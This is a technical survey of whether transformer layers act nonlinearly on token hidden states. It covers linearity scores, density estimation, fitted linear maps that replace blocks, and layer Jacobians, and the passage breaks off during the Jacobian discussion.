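# How token representations change across transformer layers: nonlinearity and the density of hidden states

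## What it means for hidden states to change nonlinearly and to follow a density

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's large language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes every vector. The model uses the vectors from the final layer to compute the probability of each possible next token.

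The first question about hidden states is whether the change from one layer to the next is close to a single linear map, so that one matrix could replace the layer. The second is whether hidden states move toward, or at least stay within, the regions where such vectors are common. The answers matter to anyone who tries to infer what a model is computing from its middle layers, or who alters a vector there to change the model's output. They also depend heavily on definitions, because researchers use "linear" for at least four different claims and measure "density" over at least three different populations of vectors.

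### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. A layer, or block, consists of an attention part and a feed-forward network (often "MLP" in papers), and each of them adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what was there. For one position:

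h_next = h + f(h, context)

Here h is the hidden state that enters the block, "context" stands for the hidden states at earlier positions in the same text, and f is everything the block adds. The difference h_next − h is the step. Only attention carries information between positions. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that the feed-forward network works on the current position alone. Because each block only adds to the hidden state, that state is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the block outputs so far. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) attributes the increase in vector length with depth to this growing sum.

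A linear map doubles its output when its input doubles, and an affine map is a linear map plus a fixed offset. Three components of f are not affine. Normalization, which comes before each part of the block, rescales the vector to a standard size, so doubling its input leaves its output unchanged. Attention takes a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions. For fixed weights that sum is linear, but the weights come from a softmax (a function that exponentiates a list of scores and scales them to add up to one), and the scores depend on the same hidden states. The feed-forward network multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice for the nonlinear function is Swish, x · sigmoid(x), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero.

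Elhage and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", meaning that each block adds its output to the stream. This description worked well for them because they studied mostly small models without feed-forward networks and set normalization aside. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University site, objects that adding is a much weaker property than linearity. If an experimenter adds a vector v to the hidden state at layer 5, the state at layer 20 is still a sum of block outputs. But every output after layer 5 has changed in ways that depend on the activation functions and the normalization, so the state at layer 20 does not simply shift by v. The objection is mathematically correct, but only measurement can show how far a trained model departs from linearity.

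### Four claims that go by the name "linear"

One claim is that the next state is an affine function of the current one, h_next ≈ Ah + b, with the same matrix A and offset b for every state. Another is that the step between them is affine, h_next − h ≈ Bh + c. If the equations hold exactly, the claims are equivalent, since B is A minus the identity matrix. As approximations, they can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose the states entering a layer have variance 100, and the layer adds a step of variance 1 that is unpredictable from the state. Leaving the state unchanged then accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variance of the next state, while no map accounts for any of the variance of the step. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 0.99 for several model families. That score is for the next state, and it fell markedly once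 they subtracted the incoming state.

Some authors mean instead that a layer is linear near one particular state. Any smooth function is, to a first approximation, and its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives at that state, approximates the effect of small changes. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses a different matrix. It freezes the nonlinear factors at their values for one input, leaving a linear system that reproduces the model's output for that input with a relative error of about one in a million. For swish at x = 2, the sigmoid factor is 0.88, and the frozen function 0.88x gives exactly the right output, 1.76. At x = 1 the true output is 0.73, while the frozen function gives 0.88 and the tangent line at 2 gives 0.67. The frozen matrix is therefore exact at its own input but, in this example, less accurate than the derivative nearby. Golden states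 that the matrix fails in the neighbourhood of its input and that every new input needs a new matrix, so his result is compatible with any amount of nonlinearity across inputs.

The linear representation hypothesis is the separate claim that a model stores a feature, such as the sentiment of a sentence, along a direction in the space of hidden states. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers some. The strong form has counterexamples, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They argue that the weak form is hard to falsify. Neither form specifies how a layer changes a state, since a linear map can carry the circle of weekdays from one layer to the next and a nonlinear layer can write its result along a single direction.

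Context also complicates the two affine claims. Suppose a layer adds to each state half of the vector at the previous position. This layer has no nonlinearity, but an affine map that gets only the current state as input will predict the step badly because it doesn't receive the previous vector. It may still do better than chance, since neighbouring words are related and the current state already holds some information about them. A poor affine fit can therefore reflect missing context as well as nonlinearity, and separating the two requires measuring how much better a nonlinear function of the same state predicts the step.

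Quemy (2026) made this comparison in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, using 64,000 individual states of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Affine maps explained between 45% and 92% of the variance of the step, depending on the layer. At the worst layer, they left 55% unexplained, and a trained nonlinear network recovered at most 15 percentage points of that. Much of the rest presumably came from other positions, but some may be nonlinearity that the network failed to learn, since it recovered 62% of a known nonlinear term that Quemy added to the data. After correcting for this, Quemy estimates that the median non-affine share of the step is 17%.

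He also fitted mean trajectories, which average the states at all positions that precede a given next token. The share for these was about 3%. Averaging over contexts removes most of what is specific to each context, including much of the nonlinearity. Finding near-linear steps for averages therefore does not establish that the steps are near-linear for the individual states the model computes.

### Bent paths

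A token's hidden states trace a path through the layers, and several groups have measured how much such paths bend. The amount of bending doesn't show whether a layer is nonlinear, because linear layers can produce a bent path and nonlinear layers can produce a straight one.

The path of one state through many layers doesn't show whether each layer is linear. Rotation by 90 degrees is a linear map, but applying it twice takes the point (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then to (−1, 0), a path that makes a right-angled turn and is 1.41 times as long as the straight line between its ends. The map that takes x to x + x² is nonlinear, but it takes 1 to 2, then to 6, then to 42, all on one line. A path can bend even when no step depends on the state. If one layer adds (1, 0) to every state and the next adds (0, 1), every path turns a corner. Testing a layer for linearity requires sending many different states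 through it and checking whether a single linear map fits them all.

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) measured the angle between successive steps in three small models. They found sharper turns for reasoning and analogy prompts (about 41 to 48 degrees) than for small changes of wording (15 to 18 degrees), and they take a large angle as evidence of "non-linear traversal of representation space". The difference between prompts may well be real, but it describes the shape of the paths.

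Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, report the opposite finding, that training straightens paths, and call this straightness "linearity". Their score sets every step to length one and divides the number of layers by the distance from start to end, so a straight path scores 1 and a less direct path scores higher. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. In a model of 32 layers, a path whose steps were all at right angles to each other would score 5.7, so even the trained paths are far from straight. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, compared real paths with randomized ones and found that the real paths had more turns well away from a right angle and a higher ratio of path length to end-to-end distance. These measurements don't test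 whether an affine map could replace a layer.

### Density, score, and what "following" could mean

The density of hidden states at a point is roughly the share of all states that fall in a small region around it, divided by the region's volume. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the density, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s in every direction, the score at x is (m − x)/s², which points toward the mean and grows with distance from it.

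A density always belongs to a population, and three populations turn up in this literature.

- The tokens within one context: the few hundred or few thousand vectors that one text produces at one layer. Much of the theory of attention concerns these, because they are the vectors that act on each other.
- Individual states over a corpus: one vector for every position in every text, so that common words dominate.
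- Vocabulary means: one vector for each token in the vocabulary. For "dog", Quemy averages over all positions just before the word, such as the "the" in "he walked the dog" and the "her" in "she fed her dog". A rare word then counts as much as a common one.

Results for one population do not carry over to another. If the tokens within each context move closer together while the contexts move apart, density rises within every context but falls over the corpus. Quemy similarly points out that a theory in which each layer lowers an energy defined on the tokens of one context could be true alongside his own negative result for vocabulary means.

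Even with the population fixed, "the states follow the density" can mean three things. The strictest reading is that each step climbs the log-density, meaning that it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the score. Quemy (2026) tested this reading and rejected it for two small models. A weaker reading is that states stay where natural states of that layer are common. The third is that each state keeps its density rank, so a state that is in a sparse region relative to the others at layer 2 is still in one at layer 10.

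A simple example shows how these differ. Suppose a layer adds the same vector to every state in a Gaussian cloud. The states keep their density ranks, and each is as typical of the new layer as it was of the old one. Yet only half of them, those on the trailing side of the cloud, moved in a direction of increasing density under the original distribution.

Ranks are also safer to compare between layers than densities. If a layer doubles the length of every 768-dimensional vector, the density at every state falls by a factor of 2^768, but the ranks stay the same.

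The middle reading is nearly trivial for ordinary states. Natural states at layer 10 define the density at layer 10, so most of them lie where natural states are common. The reading becomes a substantive claim for vectors produced in other ways, such as a state to which an experimenter has added a vector or one that a fitted map predicted. Such a vector may land in a region where the model's later layers have rarely received inputs.

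Points can be common in a region where the density is far below its peak. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, almost all points lie about 28 units from the centre. The density there is about e^384 times lower than at the centre, but the region near the centre has so little volume that practically no points fall in it. A state that followed the score all the way to the peak would therefore end up where natural states are practically never found.

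### Estimating a density in hundreds of dimensions

The density of a model's hidden states has no known formula, so it has to be estimated from samples. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance r from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour among n samples, then divides the share k/n by the volume of a ball of radius r. That volume grows as r to the power d, where d is the number of dimensions, so a 10% error in r changes the estimate by a factor of 4.6 in 16 dimensions and by more than 10³¹ in 768. Distances also become less informative in high dimensions. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts, the nearest and farthest points end up almost equally far away unless the sample grows exponentially with the dimension.

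Kernel density estimation, which replaces each sample with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps, also needs far more samples as the dimension grows. The error formulas in Chen's *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (2017) imply that for a smooth density in d dimensions, the typical error shrinks at best like n to the power −2/(d + 4), where n is the number of samples. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many samples in 16 dimensions and about 10¹¹⁶ times as many in 768. For the density's gradient, halving the error in 16 dimensions takes about 2,000 times as many. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) finds that for the error to vanish, the dimension must grow at least slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size. The natural logarithm of a billion is only about 21, though the result concerns limits and gives no cut-off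 for a particular sample.

These rates apply to point clouds that fill their space. If hidden states lie close to a curved surface of few dimensions, the dimension of the surface matters instead. The point-adaptive nearest-neighbour estimator, described in *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering* (2018) and implemented in the software package *DADApy* (2022), relies on this. It computes volumes in the lower dimension, and for each point it picks the largest neighbourhood over which a statistical test detects no change in density. The user still has to estimate the lower dimension, and an error in that estimate changes the exponent to which distances are raised when computing volumes. The ranking of points by density is less sensitive to this error because, when k and d are the same for all points, a point with a nearer k-th neighbour has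 a higher estimated density whatever d is.

Quemy used the other common solution, projecting the states onto 16 directions of large variation before looking for neighbours. He estimated the direction of the score as the average displacement from a state to its 48 nearest neighbours. On an artificial Gaussian cloud of the same size as his data, this agreed well with the true direction (a cosine of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). It is harder to say how well the estimate works on real hidden states, whose cloud is not Gaussian. Neighbourhoods also become less local as directions are added. The 64 nearest states, which he used to estimate the step, reached out to 11% of the cloud's radius with 8 directions and 28% with 64. Two states that are neighbours in the projection may also be far apart in the dimensions it drops, since the 16 directions held 79% of the variance in the middle of the network,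 52% at the output, and only 12% at the input.

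## Linear maps fitted between layers and substituted for blocks

A researcher can test whether a layer is close to linear by recording hidden states before and after it, fitting a linear map that predicts the later states from the earlier ones, and measuring the error on states not used in the fit. The researcher can also replace the layer with the fitted map and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer.

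### Maps between any two layers

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix between every pair of layers in each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2, whose states have 1,600 numbers, and a 24-layer BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through each model and recorded the state h at every layer for one random position per sentence. For layers i and j, they chose the matrix A that minimizes the sum of |A·h_i − h_j|² over these sentences. The map has no offset, and its only input is the state at that position, so it cannot use information that attention would bring in from the rest of the sentence.

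On 3,000 further sentences, they compared each matrix with copying the state unchanged. Copying is a natural baseline because each block only adds to the state. The fitted matrices explained more variance throughout both models. The gap was widest in BERT, where copying failed completely between most layers.

They then used a matrix to map intermediate states straight to the final layer and read off a prediction. From the early layers of GPT-2, the top predicted token matched the full model's top token in 28% to 45% of cases (Precision@1) and was among the full model's ten most likely tokens in 62% to 82%. Up to layer 44, the matrix beat copying by more than 20 percentage points. One matrix can therefore replace dozens of blocks at many positions, though in the early layers it picks a different token in most cases. Some of the agreement may come from easy positions, where the next token needs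 little computation. The matrices also worked on other text. In a 24-layer GPT-2, swapping the matrices fitted on Wikipedia with those fitted on news articles lowered Precision@1 by 5.5% to 8% on average.

*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (Seshadri, 2024) repeated the design on GPT-2-XL, Phi3-Mini and Llama2-7B and found that full matrices fit worse as the jump gets longer. It also tested matrices with a rank of only 1% of the state's width (16 for GPT-2-XL and 40 for Llama2-7B). These typically predicted the last few layers better than they predicted the next layer, probably because the next state is mostly a copy of the current one and a rank-16 matrix cannot copy 1,600 numbers. If so, much of the full matrices' good fit over short jumps is due to copying, which any residual network makes easy whatever its blocks compute.

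Yom Din and colleagues also tested which part of a block could best be replaced by a linear map. In the 24-layer GPT-2, they fitted separate matrices for attention, the feed-forward network and normalization, then substituted one kind in every block after a chosen layer. Replacing attention did the least damage. The linear version of attention uses only the current position, so no information moves between positions after the chosen layer. The result suggests, as they tentatively propose, that states often gather most of the context they need in the early layers. It does not show that attention in the intact model is linear. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) uses the same kind of replacement for compression, swapping selected attention layers for least-squares linear estimates to make the model faster.

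The feed-forward network is a cleaner test case because it works on one position at a time, so a poor linear fit cannot come from missing context. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, pointed out that the usual activation functions are almost linear for large positive inputs, so these networks could in principle have learned to act as linear maps. They fitted a linear regression to each feed-forward network in BERT, using almost 900,000 tokens of European Parliament debates. The regressions left 30% to 60% of the output variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They measured this on the tokens used for the fit, but with so many tokens and only 768 inputs, overfitting can hardly have changed the figure.

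### What a linearity score of 0.99 leaves open

Two years later, Razzhigaev and colleagues reported that GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models are almost perfectly linear from one layer to the next. Their linearity score compares a matrix X of states before a layer with a matrix Y of the same tokens' states after it. Each row holds one token's state. They subtract the mean from both matrices, scale each to a total norm of 1, and compute

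linearity score = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

The map A can absorb any rescaling of X, so the score equals the share of the variance of Y that the best linear map explains, pooled over all coordinates. The score is computed on the same states used to fit the map, so pure noise would score about d/n with n tokens and d coordinates. A meaningful score therefore requires many more tokens than coordinates.

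Even with unlimited data, the score depends on the size of the step as well as on its linearity. Let r be the spread of the step relative to the spread of the incoming states, and let q be the share of the step's variance that a linear map explains. If the step is uncorrelated with the state overall, then

linearity score = 1 − (1 − q)·r²/(1 + r²)

In the earlier example of an unpredictable step with a hundredth of the state's variance, r is 0.1 and q is 0, so the score is 0.99. If the step is instead half as large as the state and 95% predictable, the score is 1 − 0.05 × 0.25/1.25, which is also 0.99. The score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a layer that adds a little noise from one that makes a large and almost linear change.

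Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the blocks' outputs are small compared with the residual stream, which they said partly explains the 0.99 score. Some later work cites the score without this qualification, but *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), a tool for models that process images as well as text, reports it both with and without the residual.

A few very large coordinates can inflate the score too. Salfati (2026) found in *Variance Is Not Importance* that after block 3 of GPT-2, two of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance of the states. A map that reproduced those two directions perfectly and predicted the mean for the other 766 would score 0.90. This can happen even when the residual is excluded, because a block's output can also have most of its variance in a few directions.

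Step size also affects how to interpret the training trends that Razzhigaev and colleagues observed. During pretraining, the average score of the full states gradually fell. They read this as growing nonlinearity, but larger steps would also lower the score. In the formula above, raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 with q fixed at zero lowers it from 0.99 to 0.96. Their fine-tuning results avoid this problem because they use the score without the residual, which rose by 0.004 to 0.38 in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks. The rise during fine-tuning is therefore not a direct reversal of the fall during pretraining, since the two scores measure different quantities.

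The same group trained models of 150 and 650 million parameters with a penalty on the angle between a token's successive states. The linearity score without the residual fell, though one might have expected it to rise. For the larger model, the average result on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The group suggests that a model forced to make smaller changes compensates by making them more nonlinear. This explanation fits the results, but they tested it only on small models trained on simple texts.

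Finally, Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the most linear layers one at a time and measured perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Removing a few layers raised perplexity only slightly, and it rose less when they replaced the layers with linear maps trained to imitate them. In several layers of OPT-1.3B, however, the linear approximation had far larger errors on a small number of tokens than on the rest. They hypothesize that rare features trigger strongly nonlinear processing on a few tokens, and that these tokens matter a great deal to the model's behaviour.

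### Feed-forward networks measured on their own

Subtracting the residual removes the copying but still leaves attention and the feed-forward network mixed together in the step. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, separated them by recording the inputs and outputs of every feed-forward network in three small models with 12 blocks each. He solved for the best affine map exactly and computed its explained variance on held-out tokens. The results, with blocks numbered from zero, follow no common pattern:

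| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 is almost linear at block 2 and strongly nonlinear at block 8, while Pythia becomes more linear toward the end. Whipp repeated the measurement on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and the values correlated with the originals at 0.95 or above. For Pythia, the median unexplained share over the twelve blocks is 20%. This is close to Quemy's estimate, made by a different method, that 17% of the steps of individual states in that model is non-affine (3% for mean trajectories).

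Whipp concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural", because GPT-2 and Pythia have the same size and activation function. The comparison rules out the activation function as the cause, but not the rest of the architecture. Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel, whereas GPT-2 runs them one after the other, and the two models encode positions differently. Training the same architecture several times on different data would be a better test.

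A few large coordinates also dominate the GPT-2 figure of 0.996. The median output coordinate of that block has an explained variance of only 0.16, and a rank-1 matrix achieves at least 90% of the full map's score. Block 0 of Pythia has a lower overall score of 0.92, but its median coordinate reaches 0.89, and the map needs a rank of 376 to reach the same 90% threshold. Pythia's block is therefore more linear than GPT-2's when measured by the typical coordinate, despite its lower score on total variance.

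Very uneven variances also make linear maps hard to train. When Whipp fitted the map for GPT-2's block 1 by gradient descent, it explained only 0.25 of the variance after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution explained 0.95. Gradient descent learns quickly along directions where the inputs vary a lot and slowly along the others, and here the largest variance was about 30 million times the smallest. A study that compares a nonlinear network with a linear map trained this way can greatly overstate the nonlinearity.

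The exact solution still depends on a finite sample. For GPT-2's block 10, Whipp's estimate was 0.67 with 15,000 tokens and 0.74 with about 30,000, and it averaged 0.43 when he split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. The low values in the table are therefore much less certain than the high ones. Too little data probably also affected his check on the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, where explained variance was only 0.04 to 0.07 and the median coordinate had a negative value. With unlimited data, the best affine map cannot do worse than predicting the mean, so a negative value points to overfitting. Whipp treats this check as indicating only a direction.

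To find out what kind of nonlinearity the linear maps miss, he also added to each map a rank-16 term made of products of inputs. The median gain in explained variance was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13, and blocks with more unexplained variance gained no more than others. Products of a few input combinations therefore explain little of the remaining variance. A sum of many such products could still explain more, given that GPT-2's feed-forward network has 3,072 hidden units.

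### Putting the maps into the model

Whipp then replaced one feed-forward network at a time with its linear map. In block 1, perplexity rose more where the map explained less of the variance. It rose by 1.1 in GPT-2, where the map explains 95%, and by 63 in Pythia, where it explains 45%. But in block 0, the replacement raised llama-160m's perplexity from about 41 to about 117, although the map explains 96% of the variance. The same replacement raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 2.6, with a map that explains 79%.

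Explained variance counts an error equally in every direction, and a model's loss does not. Suppose a block's output has two independent coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and a map reproduces the first exactly and sets the second to its mean. The map explains 99% of the variance. If later layers use only the second coordinate, it has destroyed everything they need; if they use only the first, it has done no harm. For a small error e, the change in loss is approximately

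g·e + ½ eᵀHe

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Explained variance ignores g and treats H as if it were the same in all directions.

In real models, small differences in explained variance can accompany large differences in perplexity. Salfati projected GPT-2's states in blocks 3 to 8 onto the directions of largest variance. Keeping 64 of the 768 directions preserved about 99% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 524. Keeping 256 directions preserved 99.9% of the variance, and perplexity was still 145. In llama-160m, adding Whipp's product term to the linear map for block 0 raised explained variance by only 0.002 but reduced the increase in perplexity from 76 to 43.

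Yom Din and colleagues had encountered a milder form of the problem. They built GPT-2 hybrids that alternate between real blocks and fitted matrices, and placed the matrices where they had the highest explained variance. This worked well when the hybrid kept up to about half of the real blocks, but other arrangements gave better predictions when it kept more.

A poorly fitting linear map can also replace a block with little increase in perplexity. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced single feed-forward networks with linear maps in six models. In GPT-2 Medium, each replacement from layer 2 to layer 15 raised perplexity by only 1.6% to 2.5%, and in GPT-2 Large no replacement raised it by more than 3.7%. Whipp found explained variances of 0.2 to 0.4 in roughly the same middle layers, though he measured the smallest GPT-2. The Pythia models were more sensitive. The least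 harmful replacement in each raised perplexity by between 1.9% and 8.6%, depending on the model, and replacing layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B raised it by 513%. Balogh attributes the contrast to Pythia's parallel design, which would force its feed-forward networks to perform more of the nonlinear computation, but he did not vary the design while holding the rest fixed.

If replacing a layer with a linear map raises perplexity only slightly, the map may reproduce what the layer does, or the model may hardly need the layer. Testing deletion of the layer too helps to distinguish these explanations. If deletion raises perplexity as little as the linear replacement does, the result is no evidence of linearity. In Salfati's experiments on the last block of Mistral 7B, deleting the feed-forward network raised perplexity by 3.05, whereas replacing it with its average output raised perplexity by 4.51. This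 is odd because the average necessarily approximates the real outputs at least as well as the zero output left by deletion, measured by squared error on the data used to compute the average.

Replacing a block with a fitted linear map can show whether the part of the computation that the map misses affects the final prediction. Regression on hidden states cannot show this, but it is the only one of the two methods that measures how linear the computation itself is.

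#### Where the nonlinearity is needed

Balogh also replaced the feed-forward networks with linear maps at only some positions. For each position, he computed how much the replacement increased the loss. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003, but one position in twenty had an increase of at least 0.45, which means that the probability of the correct token fell by about 36% or more. The increase in loss is concentrated in a small number of positions, much like the long-tailed errors that Razzhigaev and colleagues found in OPT-1.3B.

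He then trained a gate, a simple classifier that takes the network's input and chooses between the full network and the linear map. In GPT-2 Medium, the gate sent 25% to 56% of positions through the linear map, depending on the layer, while perplexity rose by less than 1%. Even sending a random 40% of positions through the map would raise perplexity by only about 0.6% to 1%, if using the map at every position raises it by 1.6% to 2.5%. The gates did somewhat better than that, since in 4 of 23 layers the gated model's perplexity was lower than the original's, by at most 0.10%.

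In Balogh's tests, thirteen properties of the token and its position, including word frequency and part of speech, explained between 0.2% and 1.3% of the variance in how much harm the linear substitution did. He had expected the gate to separate function words such as "the" from content words, but the early correlations that supported this did not hold up in further tests. He also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the full network in one sample of Wikipedia. Of the 149 that appeared often enough in another sample, only 47 still met the criterion, and the correlation between the tokens' average harm in the two samples was 0.04. Some of this instability is noise, because some averages were taken over as few as ten very uneven values. Still, a lookup table of tokens would be a poor guide to where nonlinearity is needed.

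His further claim that context determines which positions need the nonlinearity has weaker support. In the last layer, a gate that received only the contextual part of the input scored 0.605, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The token embedding alone scored 0.567, and the full input scored 0.609. But his results also list 0.607 for token type, and at layer 1 every version scored below 0.55, so none of these inputs predicts those positions well.

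#### Retraining around a linear layer

Balogh claims that some feed-forward networks are "actively harmful". He replaced the feed-forward networks in layers 10 to 14 of GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps, briefly fine-tuning the rest of the model after each replacement, and ended with the same perplexity as the original model. In a longer experiment, he replaced four layers and trained on about 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text, which left perplexity 10.2% lower than at the start.

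Fine-tuning on Wikipedia improves predictions on Wikipedia anyway, so the linear version should be compared with an intact model that receives the same fine-tuning. That control improved by 14.8%, while the linear version improved by 13.5% with continued training, so the four networks were slightly useful. A version with trained gates, which mix the linear and nonlinear paths, improved more than the control, by 17.3%, but it kept part of the nonlinearity. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test set of passages from fiction, rose by 19.7%.

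Whipp measured the same confound. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, GPT-2 with a linear map in place of block 1's feed-forward network had a perplexity 6.9 points lower than the untouched model. With the original feed-forward network and the same fine-tuning, perplexity fell by 20.7 points.

### Replacing whole blocks

A linear map that replaces an entire block has neither attention nor an activation function. Salfati fitted such maps to each block's step. In Mistral 7B, the share of the step that the map explained rose with depth, from 0.17 at block 0 to 0.58 at block 15 and 0.93 at block 31, the last. In GPT-2, it was about 0.95 at every block.

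These values are rough. The fit used 8,192 tokens, only twice the number of coordinates in a Mistral state. Salfati also divided the error by the total squared length of the steps instead of by their variance, so a shift shared by all tokens counts as explained if the map can reproduce it. This may be one reason his GPT-2 values are so uniform while Whipp's range from 0.22 to 0.996, although the two also measured different parts of the block.

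Replacing block 31 of Mistral with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, from a baseline of about 11. When Salfati replaced five blocks one after another, perplexity rose by 151, and the explained share for successive blocks fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Each map's errors carry through the residual stream, so the next block receives states unlike those it would normally get. A chain of linear maps can therefore fail even if each map fits its own block well.

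Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, had more success by using one map for a whole run of consecutive blocks. They choose the run over which the states change direction least. In the last block before the run, let Y be the state after attention and M the output of the feed-forward network. They then look for a matrix T such that

M·T + Y ≈ the state at the end of the run

The state passes through unchanged, and the matrix T adjusts only the most recent addition to it. T directly follows the last matrix of the feed-forward network, so the two can be multiplied together and the shortened model needs no extra parameters. The map is fitted directly to the state after the run of blocks, which avoids a chain of approximations.

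With a quarter of Llama 2 7B removed in this way and no retraining, the model kept 92.5% of its average score on ten benchmarks. A method that deletes blocks and then retrains the model preserved 90.3%. These percentages somewhat overstate how much performance all these methods preserve, because the average includes tests on which the original model did no better than chance. On CMNLI, a test with three possible answers, the model scored 33% both before and after the removal. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, its score fell from 71.3% to 59.4%, and on a test of Chinese idioms it fell from 41.6% to 25.2%. When Shopkhoev and colleagues removed larger parts of a model, they needed retraining to recover its performance.

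They also compared two ways of choosing the matrix. Least squares, which minimizes squared error on the fitting data, kept 89.9% of the benchmark average. A matrix optimized for the angle between predicted and true vectors kept 92.5%. The direction of a state may matter more than its length because the next block normalizes its input, but the two results differ by only about one percentage point in average accuracy.

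The best layers to remove depend on whether a linear map is used to repair the model afterwards. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated every possible subset of layer groups in models from four families, about 53,000 shortened models, with and without this repair. Removing layers from separate places in the network worked best without repair, but removing one contiguous run worked best with it. Su, Xiang and colleagues explain that removing two neighbouring layers together has effects that removing each alone does not, and that a linear map can compensate for much of this joint effect. Methods that ignored the repair when choosing layers missed the best repaired model by up to 189%.

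By choosing the layers to remove and the repair together, Su and colleagues reached perplexities 20% to 66% lower than ReplaceMe's on five models with up to 27 billion parameters. Earlier replacement results therefore understate how well linear maps can replace blocks. Su and colleagues also found that a second-order expansion of the loss can identify the best run of layers to remove, using a single forward and backward pass through the intact model.

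## The derivatives of trained layers

A fitted map summarizes how a layer treats many states at once, while a derivative describes how it treats small changes around one state. If a state h changes by a small vector δ, the layer's output changes by about J·δ, where J is the Jacobian at h. For a transformer block,

J = I + R, with R = ∂f/∂h

The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection, which carries the incoming state past the block unchanged. R is the derivative of the step.

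Every smooth layer is nearly linear close to any one state, so nonlinearity appears only as differences in the Jacobian J between states. If J is the same everywhere, the layer is affine. Suppose the states are single numbers x, spread evenly around zero, and the step is |x|. The step is exactly linear near x = 3, with slope 1, and near x = −3, with slope −1. Yet the best affine map predicts the same step for every state and explains none of the variance. The average slope is zero, as it would be if the step were always zero.

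### Jacobians of three large models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-2 through each model and differentiated each layer at the last token's hidden state. For Llama, this gives 1,000 matrices of size 4,096 by 4,096 at each of 32 layers. They repeated the analysis on an untrained and a partly trained OLMo to separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

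They passed each state through its block without the tokens that preceded it. A lone token has an attention weight of 1 on itself whatever its state, so the softmax contributes nothing to the derivative. When earlier tokens are present, a change in the state also changes how much weight each of them receives. The Jacobians are therefore exact for a block processing a single token but not for a block processing a text. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes how to avoid this problem for normalization and the feed-forward network by recording their inputs during an ordinary run of the model and differentiating each part at those inputs.

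### Rotation and symmetry

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If a matrix rotates vectors within a plane, it has a pair of complex eigenvalues for that plane. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged the 1,000 Jacobians of each layer and found that about 98% of the average's eigenvalues came in complex pairs, in every model and at every layer. They conclude that transformers carry information through rotations at every depth.

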